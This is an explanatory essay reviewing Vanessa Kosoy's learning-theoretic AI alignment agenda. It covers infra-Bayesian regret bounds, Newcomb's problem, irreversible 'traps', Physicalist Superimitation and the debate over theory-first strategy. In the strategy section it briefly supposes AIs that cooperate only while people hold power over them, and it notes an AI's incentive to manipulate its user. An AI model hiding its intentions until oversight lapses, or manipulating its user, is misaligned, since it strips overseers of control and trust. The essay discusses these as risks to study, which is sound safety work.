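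Appel and Kosoy (2025) give a more general version of this reply in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They point out that a good infra-Bayesian learner also exploits a friendly environment. More than one of its hypotheses can be true at once, and in the long run it earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. For example, if the learner has the true hypothesis that A's chance of paying never falls below 0.8, it will earn at least about 0.8 per pull in the long run.

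Such a learner exists when there are two arms. It may not exist when there are infinitely many, and Kosoy warns that hypotheses of the form "the expected reward is at least this much" often make learning very slow if the agent sees only its reward. So the reply is sound, but it depends on someone choosing a suitable hypothesis class.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind and tested them on small problems. In one test with two arms, the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, and had a better worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme or another. This isn't very impressive because, as Aryal and colleagues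 acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

In another, more informative test, one arm gave a reward with a probability of 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior both had a median regret of 9.6. Regret is the reward an agent lost compared with one that knew everything. A Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure that the world was safe had a median regret of 609.6.

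But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the cautious agent lost as much as if it had pulled the wrong arm 99 times. Caution therefore helps if the alternative is a prior that is badly wrong about danger, but otherwise it can lose a lot of reward. For an AI defence system, being badly wrong about danger seems much worse than being too cautious, but a system that gives up most of the available reward in a safe world might provide little defence.

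### Newcomb's problem

Omega comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented. There are two boxes, a transparent one with \$1,000 in it and an opaque one. The agent can take only the opaque box or both. Omega has already predicted the choice. If it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put \$1 million in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
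|---|---:|---:|
| Take only the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives \$1,000 more in either column, so many classical accounts of rationality recommend it. But if Omega predicts well, agents who take both boxes get \$1,000 and agents who take only one get \$1 million. Kosoy tells Petillo that this is a special case of nonrealizability. Omega simulates the agent, so the agent can't simulate Omega without circularity, and its hypotheses can't include a complete description of the world.

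A naive use of the worst-case rule gets this wrong. If the credal set contains a world where the box is full and one where it is empty, the worst case is \$0 for taking one box and \$1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both.

Kosoy and Appel's repair is a device they call "Nirvana". Each world in the set now comes with a prediction, and if the agent does something that contradicts the prediction, it gets an infinite reward. In the table, this replaces the top right and bottom left entries with infinity:

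$$\text{opaque box only: } \min(1{,}000{,}000,\ \infty) = 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } \min(\infty,\ 1{,}000) = 1{,}000$$

An agent following the worst-case rule now takes one box. The infinite reward is only a device for making the minimum ignore worlds where Omega was wrong, since the minimum is never infinite when a smaller value is available. The agent doesn't expect to reach Nirvana. In every world that remains, the prediction matches what the agent does. The advantage is that the contents of the box can stay fixed in each world, so the agent doesn't have to believe that its choice changes them retroactively.

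The trick needs adjusting if Omega sometimes makes mistakes, because a wrong prediction can then happen and doesn't bring infinite reward. One solution is to treat the prediction as perfect and assume the errors occur when Omega fills the box. If Omega fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, taking one box is worth \$990,000 and taking both is worth \$11,000, so taking one box is still better.

Aryal and colleagues ran a version with \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 or nothing in the opaque one. They didn't use Nirvana, and instead let the agent's beliefs depend directly on its policy. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box is better when

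$$10\alpha > 10(1-\alpha) + 1$$

which means when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and this is where the agent switched. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. It had nothing to learn, and no set of possibilities to take a worst case over. The test confirms that the program works more than it confirms the theory.

### What Kosoy and others have proved

To prove that an agent learns, Kosoy needs a measure of how well it does. In a robust bandit, the learner picks an arm $x$ in each round, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for this arm, and the learner sees the outcome. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

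$$R_T = T \max_{x} \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{P}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. The first term is what somebody who knew $h^*$, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner may never catch up with this benchmark. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Leaving out constants, it would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

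Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that a first result of this kind was nearly ready. It became a master's thesis in 2024, and a version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. For hypotheses that consist of linear constraints on the average outcome, as in the traffic example, Kosoy proved a regret bound of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, the algorithm picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best worst-case arm for that hypothesis until it has learned enough to rule out more hypotheses. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what that hypothesis leaves open, which is also part of the answer to the complaint about caution.

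Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a kind of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world and so affect what the agent can do next. Their setting has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with the world returning to the same starting point after every episode. They proved a bound of

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right)$$

The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new bound is better when there are many episodes. Part of the method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a gambler who bets against the current forecast, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the gamblers' total wealth never changes. A true hypothesis would keep winning if the forecasts stayed bad, so the forecasts can't stay bad for long. But the algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

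*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses this problem in the simpler setting without states. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ regret when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the constraints and rewards are linear. No algorithm can achieve lower regret, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first had a bound of $T^{2/3}$, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to $\sqrt{T}$ working from their notes.

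The same paper shows that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, so it almost certainly has no efficient solution in that case. This is a serious restriction, because a simplex is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. A slightly richer kind of constraint also makes the problem NP-hard. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

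None of this is close to a general agent. The efficient algorithm has no states, and the one with states works only when there are few enough to list. Neither uses anything like the frugal universal prior. The agents that Aryal and colleagues built handle only small problems without states, and their regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Irreversible mistakes

All these bounds also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Choosing a bad arm lowers the reward for only one round, and after a bad episode the learner returns to the start. In the real world, an agent can make irreversible mistakes, such as falling off a cliff.

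Kosoy calls such irreversible transitions "traps", and the usual definition of learning fails when they are possible. Imagine two doors that lock behind whoever goes through. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door to nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped. If an agent goes left with probability $q$, its regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-q)T$ in the first world and $qT$ in the second. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, whatever $q$ is. The agent learns which world it is in only after the door has locked, when it can no longer switch. The worst-case rule doesn't help, because both doors have the same worst case. With a prior over the possible worlds, finding the best policy is still NP-hard, even for a small number of simple deterministic worlds.

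Kosoy sees the same difficulty in developing AI by trial and error, so a theory that assumed the difficulty didn't exist would leave out what matters most for safety. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists some ways to address it. One is to start with actions known to be safe and hope that exploring them reveals more safe actions. The agent would then aim only to do as well as possible among the actions it can discover this way. Somebody has to supply the first safe actions, and an agent with a rich prior can only be approximately sure that a new one is safe. Another idea is to let the agent experiment on computer programs before the world, because running a program rarely does irreversible harm. Kosoy presents both ideas as directions for research, not as solutions.

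## How would the theory make AI safer, and could it arrive in time?

A mathematical theory of agents would make AI safer only once somebody used it to build or check a real AI. Kosoy hopes the theory will first provide a rigorous definition of an aligned agent. Researchers could then look for algorithms that provably meet that definition.

### What a proof of safety would give

Kosoy compares such proofs with those in cryptography. Cryptographers usually can't prove outright that a code is secure, so they prove that anyone who could break it could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, and they conjecture that this problem is too hard. The evidence for the conjecture is mostly that capable people have spent decades looking for a fast method without finding one. Kosoy told Petillo that arguments for alignment could rest on similar conjectures, and that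 debates about whether a design is safe currently come down to "hand waving philosophical arguments".

A proof wouldn't bring certainty. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, it would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the proof's assumptions. If a system is safe whenever the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are all true, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \text{ is false})$$

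If the proof has ten assumptions that are each 99% likely to be true, it guarantees only that the risk is at most 10%. That isn't much comfort if the risk is extinction, but researchers at least know which assumptions to check, whereas an informal argument may depend on some that nobody has noticed.

Some assumptions could fail for mundane reasons. As Kosoy points out, a provably secure protocol doesn't help somebody who uses their birthday as a password. Similarly, a proof about an AI might assume that running a program never has side effects, when some programs could exploit a flaw in the hardware. Checking the assumptions could take knowledge from outside computer science, such as physics or cognitive science.

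Cryptographers have a further advantage, because they largely agree on what it means for a code to be secure. Kosoy proposes defining an aligned AI as one that approximately maximises its user's expected utility, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The definition doesn't need to ask for more accurate beliefs, because an AI that starts from the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence will still end up knowing more than the user. If it starts from very different beliefs, it might settle on a hypothesis that the user would never have accepted, and act on it with catastrophic results.

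### Three routes from theory to practice

In the interview, Kosoy describes three ways the theory could affect real systems. One is to combine it with a future theory of deep learning, so that researchers could prove things about neural networks, or at least make strong arguments about them.

This route depends on a theory that doesn't exist yet, and some researchers think the usual tools for building it are the wrong ones. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a sequence of posts by Jesse Hoogland (2023), argues that classical learning theory starts from mistaken assumptions, and that what it measures and tries to achieve is also wrong for deep learning. A standard example shows the kind of problem Hoogland has in mind. Classical bounds say that a model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by at most about

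$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many different patterns the model could fit. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks which classify images well can also memorise the same images with random labels. This means that $d$ is at least about as large as $n$, so the bound allows an error of 100% and explains nothing about why the networks do well.

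This objection doesn't refute Kosoy's own results, which aren't meant to explain deep learning. It matters more for the hope of joining Kosoy's theory with a theory of deep learning. Hoogland expects a useful theory of deep learning to build on singular learning theory, which looks quite different from Kosoy's mathematics, though one reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sees possible connections between them.

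Opinion on theories of deep learning has improved a little in 2026. *Quick Paper Review* is hopeful because different networks seem to learn similar representations, apparently due to similar properties in many datasets. This fits Kosoy's guess that real data share some simple property that makes them learnable. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* reports that a second look at the literature turned up parts more interesting than expected. But the discussion around *The paper that killed deep learning theory* sets a demanding standard: any theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning needs a clear new insight or interesting empirical results.

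The second route is to build AI from new algorithms that people understand from the start. It offers the strongest guarantees, but the new algorithms would have to compete with deep learning, and so far Kosoy's efficient algorithms handle only very simple problems. Some of the same research applies to both this route and the first. In the funding request for CORAL, Kosoy writes that a theory of how learners exploit compositional structure might either explain deep learning or lead to competitive alternatives.

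The third route is analogy. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step, it moves the entry a little towards what it has just learned:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward it received, $s'$ is the next state, $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With finitely many states, the table provably converges to the right values if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state and $\eta$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so the proof no longer applies, but the method learned to play Atari games well. Kosoy imagines the same relationship between a simple agent that is provably aligned and a practical one that resembles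 it.

This is probably the easiest route, but it gives the weakest assurance. When deep Q-learning goes wrong, the program gets a bad score and its designers can adjust it. If an AI defence system went wrong, they might not get a second attempt. The analogy would have to preserve alignment as well as performance, but the history of deep Q-learning is evidence only about performance.

### Physicalist Superimitation

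Kosoy also has a particular design in mind, which she calls Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it much more effectively than the user could. She thinks the case for the general theory is much stronger than the case for this design, but the design is the most concrete picture of where the theory might lead.

The design treats people as computations, so the AI first has to work out which computations the universe is running. It does this using infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes the universe from the outside rather than through the agent's own observations. As Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. If 7 × 9 were 42, calculators would display 42, so the universe computes 7 × 9.

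There are also cases in between. Suppose that a program outputs 0 or 1, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the probabilities of each physical history $\varphi$ in the two cases. The probability that the universe runs the program is then at least

$$1 - \sum_{\varphi} \min\big(P_0(\varphi),\, P_1(\varphi)\big)$$

If the only trace of the program is a screen that shows the correct output 90% of the time, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1, so the probability is at least 0.8. This makes sense because the screen behaves just like one that copies the output 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin.

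Next, the AI picks out the computations that are agents. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so Kosoy scores a system's agency by how well it pursues a goal, minus a penalty for how complicated the goal is. A utility function that rewards whatever the system does is about as complicated as the behaviour itself, so it gives a score of roughly zero.

The AI then has to find its user among all these agents, which might include animals, other AIs and people who lived long ago. Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. Early in the AI's history, no other agent would have such a short causal loop with it. The designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counted as an agent.

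After that, the AI infers the user's utility function, using only the user as they were before it began to influence them. This removes the incentive to manipulate the user into wanting something easier to provide. Finally, it chooses the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} \zeta(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U_\mu]$$

I leave out the worst-case rule for simplicity. Without it, this is the usual formula for an ideal agent, except that each hypothesis $\mu$ has its own utility function $U_\mu$, which is the user's utility function if $\mu$ is true. The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

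Kosoy described this to Petillo as inverse reinforcement learning "on steroids". Inverse reinforcement learning infers what somebody wants from what they do. Simple versions assume that people already know everything about their environment and always act perfectly, whereas Kosoy's design treats them as still learning, perhaps imperfectly. If designers attach sensors to a person's muscles, the AI might come to care about the sensor signals instead of the person. Kosoy's design addresses this by treating the person as a computation, which has no ambiguous boundary, at least in theory. The computation also includes the person's thoughts as well as their behaviour.

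### What the design still lacks

Nobody has made Physicalist Superimitation fully rigorous or found an algorithm for it. One difficulty is that the AI can infer a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, whose performance it could not improve. If the user is imperfect, mistakes in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy's best answer is to model the AI as having better computing hardware than the user, so that it can pursue the same goal more effectively.

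It is unsettled whether even ideal behaviour is enough to identify a user's goals. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal behaviour must be essentially the same, up to a change of scale. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. This gap is serious because an AI that can't distinguish two goals by observing ideal behaviour may pursue the wrong one once it can do things the user never could.

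Physicalism introduced a stranger problem, the "monotonicity principle". In the original framework, an agent could never be sure that a program wasn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal it. In the example of the screen, the probability could be anything from 0.8 to 1. An agent that wants the program to run can plan around the worst case of 0.8 and try to raise it. But if the agent wants the program not to run, the worst case is 1 whatever it does. An agent in this framework could therefore want more happy people to exist, but it couldn't object to a computation that consists of somebody suffering.

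*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove this constraint. Roughly, they keep only the possibilities in which as few computations run as the evidence allows, so the probability in the example is 0.8. Kosoy had called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework, so this is real progress. But a physicalist agent still cares only about computations. Kosoy told Filan that it doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it, or care how many identical copies of somebody exist. A user who disagrees would have values that the AI can't represent.

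### Theory first or capabilities first

In the December 2023 essay on strategy, Kosoy wants theorists to use a halt in other capabilities research to work on the theory until they can propose an alignment method with high confidence. Ideally, they would leave the results most useful for building powerful AI until last. They would then start with tests that would do little harm if the theory were wrong. If a test failed, they would return to the theory. Otherwise, they would try more ambitious tests until they could deploy a defence system.

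In the incremental order, which is roughly what safety-conscious AI companies say they follow, developers first advance capabilities by any means, then look for a way to align the new system, check it with experiments and interpretability tools, and repeat. Kosoy worries that less careful developers will learn of each advance and build on it before anyone has aligned it. Theoretical results can leak too, but turning them into a dangerous system usually takes more work. Kosoy also thinks nobody can check alignment reliably enough. If AIs cooperate only while people have power over them, people could gradually hand over the economy without seeing anything wrong. A surprising new design could also make earlier alignment methods useless just when developers need them.

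Kosoy admits that developing the theory first fails if somebody else builds dangerous AI before it is ready. Companies have not stopped building AI, so in practice theorists have to work while others pursue the incremental plan, and hope to finish in time.

Yudkowsky doubts that Kosoy's order would work even with a halt. In a comment on Kosoy's review of Christiano, he wrote that solutions on paper won't work either, and that humanity should back off and augment human intelligence first. When someone asked what the augmented people would do other than combine theory with safe experiments on weak systems, Yudkowsky replied that they could solve the problem however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work when they sometimes don't.

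Kosoy thinks making adults much more intelligent is probably harder than aligning AI. It might also change people's values in ways that are hard to detect, and the necessary experiments are probably illegal in most countries. These are good reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's alternative, but they don't show that unaugmented people can find the right theory.

A commenter on the strategy essay was happy to take more time but saw no reason to spend it on mathematics. The commenter doubted that anybody could use mathematics to get from atoms to human values in a form that people could implement, and said that machine learning and psychology use mathematics without depending on proofs. Another reader asked whether this showed that AI doesn't need proofs, or only that those fields aren't mature enough to make AI safe. The commenter conceded that practice in other fields doesn't settle the matter, but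 still thought the case for mathematics rested on intuition.

Some people doubt that the theory is possible. Kosoy replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at it before trying something else. Kosoy also thinks a theory can help people who never calculate with it, as concepts like heat and entropy help engineers think about engines. The history of engines supports both sides. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before anybody had a good theory of them, but they later learned from the theory the greatest efficiency that any engine could achieve. Early boilers also exploded, but engineering as a whole could survive those disasters and learn from them.

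A researcher at PIBBSS, an organisation that supports AI safety research, took a more mixed view in 2025. They think a useful understanding of AI needs more theory, but have seen too many projects that are mainly an excuse for scientists to fund their hobbies. Even good theorists can fall into "elegance traps", where they keep extending one big programme long after it stops producing new ideas or applications. But some great discoveries came from people who followed their sense of elegance while everyone around them was sceptical.

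This is a fair worry about Kosoy's agenda. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that physicalism is probably getting at some "deeper truth" because it also solves several problems it wasn't designed for. That is evidence for the theory, but researchers misled by a theory's elegance could have the same impression. One of Kosoy's own criteria for a good theory is practical usefulness, which the agenda hasn't yet met.

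### Time and people

In 2023, Kosoy estimated that dangerous AI was still decades away. This was one of Kosoy's main reasons for not following MIRI into policy work, since MIRI had concluded that there was no time to develop the theory. The estimate looks much too long now. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Such a system needn't be able to cause extinction, but it could speed up the development of one that can. Kosoy's LessWrong posts since the interview are mostly about papers, lectures and mentoring, and none revises the estimate.

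Kosoy already thought in 2023 that there was no time to waste. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* ends with the hope of seeing its readers in 2028. But its plan is long, because researchers would have to solve the main problems with AIXI, make Physicalist Superimitation rigorous under unrealistic assumptions, and then make those assumptions more realistic. At a fairly late stage, they would have a design that people could use if all capabilities research stopped and they had 100 years to get the AI started. The design would need more work before anyone could use it in the real world.

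Kosoy thinks more people would speed up the work a lot. Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replies that the learning-theoretic agenda has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. In a later update, Kosoy wrote that these problems still outnumbered competent researchers. Students on the MATS training programme have worked on some of the problems, including how several infra-Bayesian agents might bargain with each other.

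The core team is still tiny, and it depends on grants. In the unsuccessful request for a third researcher, Kosoy lists the past year's funders as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. A shortage of money, as well as of talent, may be limiting the agenda's growth.

The UK government has also shown some interest. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from its AI Security Institute (AISI), cites Kosoy in calling for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies. It calls for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a computer find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis. This is close to the frugal universal prior, which is central to Kosoy's own agenda and still unsolved. AISI lists the problem among those on which it knows of no earlier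 work.

### What AI can prove

The shortage of theorists may matter less now that AI systems prove major open theorems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found a proof that improved one of the regret bounds in Kosoy's 2026 paper with Pathak. But Kosoy and Pathak had already defined the problem, including what the learner should know, what its adversary could do and how to measure its losses.

Definitions are harder to delegate to an AI. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of alignment, but not that the definition captures what people care about. Monotonicity, for example, was mathematically sound but described an agent that couldn't object to suffering. An AI could have derived that consequence quickly, but somebody still had to recognise it as unacceptable.

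AI can still help indirectly, because researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by working out what follows from it. An AI that quickly finds counterexamples could have saved time on Kosoy's false conjecture about utility functions, and it could let a small team try many more definitions. The speedup depends on how much of their time theorists spend on proofs. If they spend half, instant proofs would only double their speed.

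AI might also speed up dangerous research more than alignment research. In the review of Christiano, Kosoy points out that goals in capabilities research may be much easier to specify formally than goals in alignment, which makes it easier to train AI to pursue them. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is more hopeful, writing that few people have thought hard about what automated alignment researchers should do, and that Kosoy's problems might be a good place to start.
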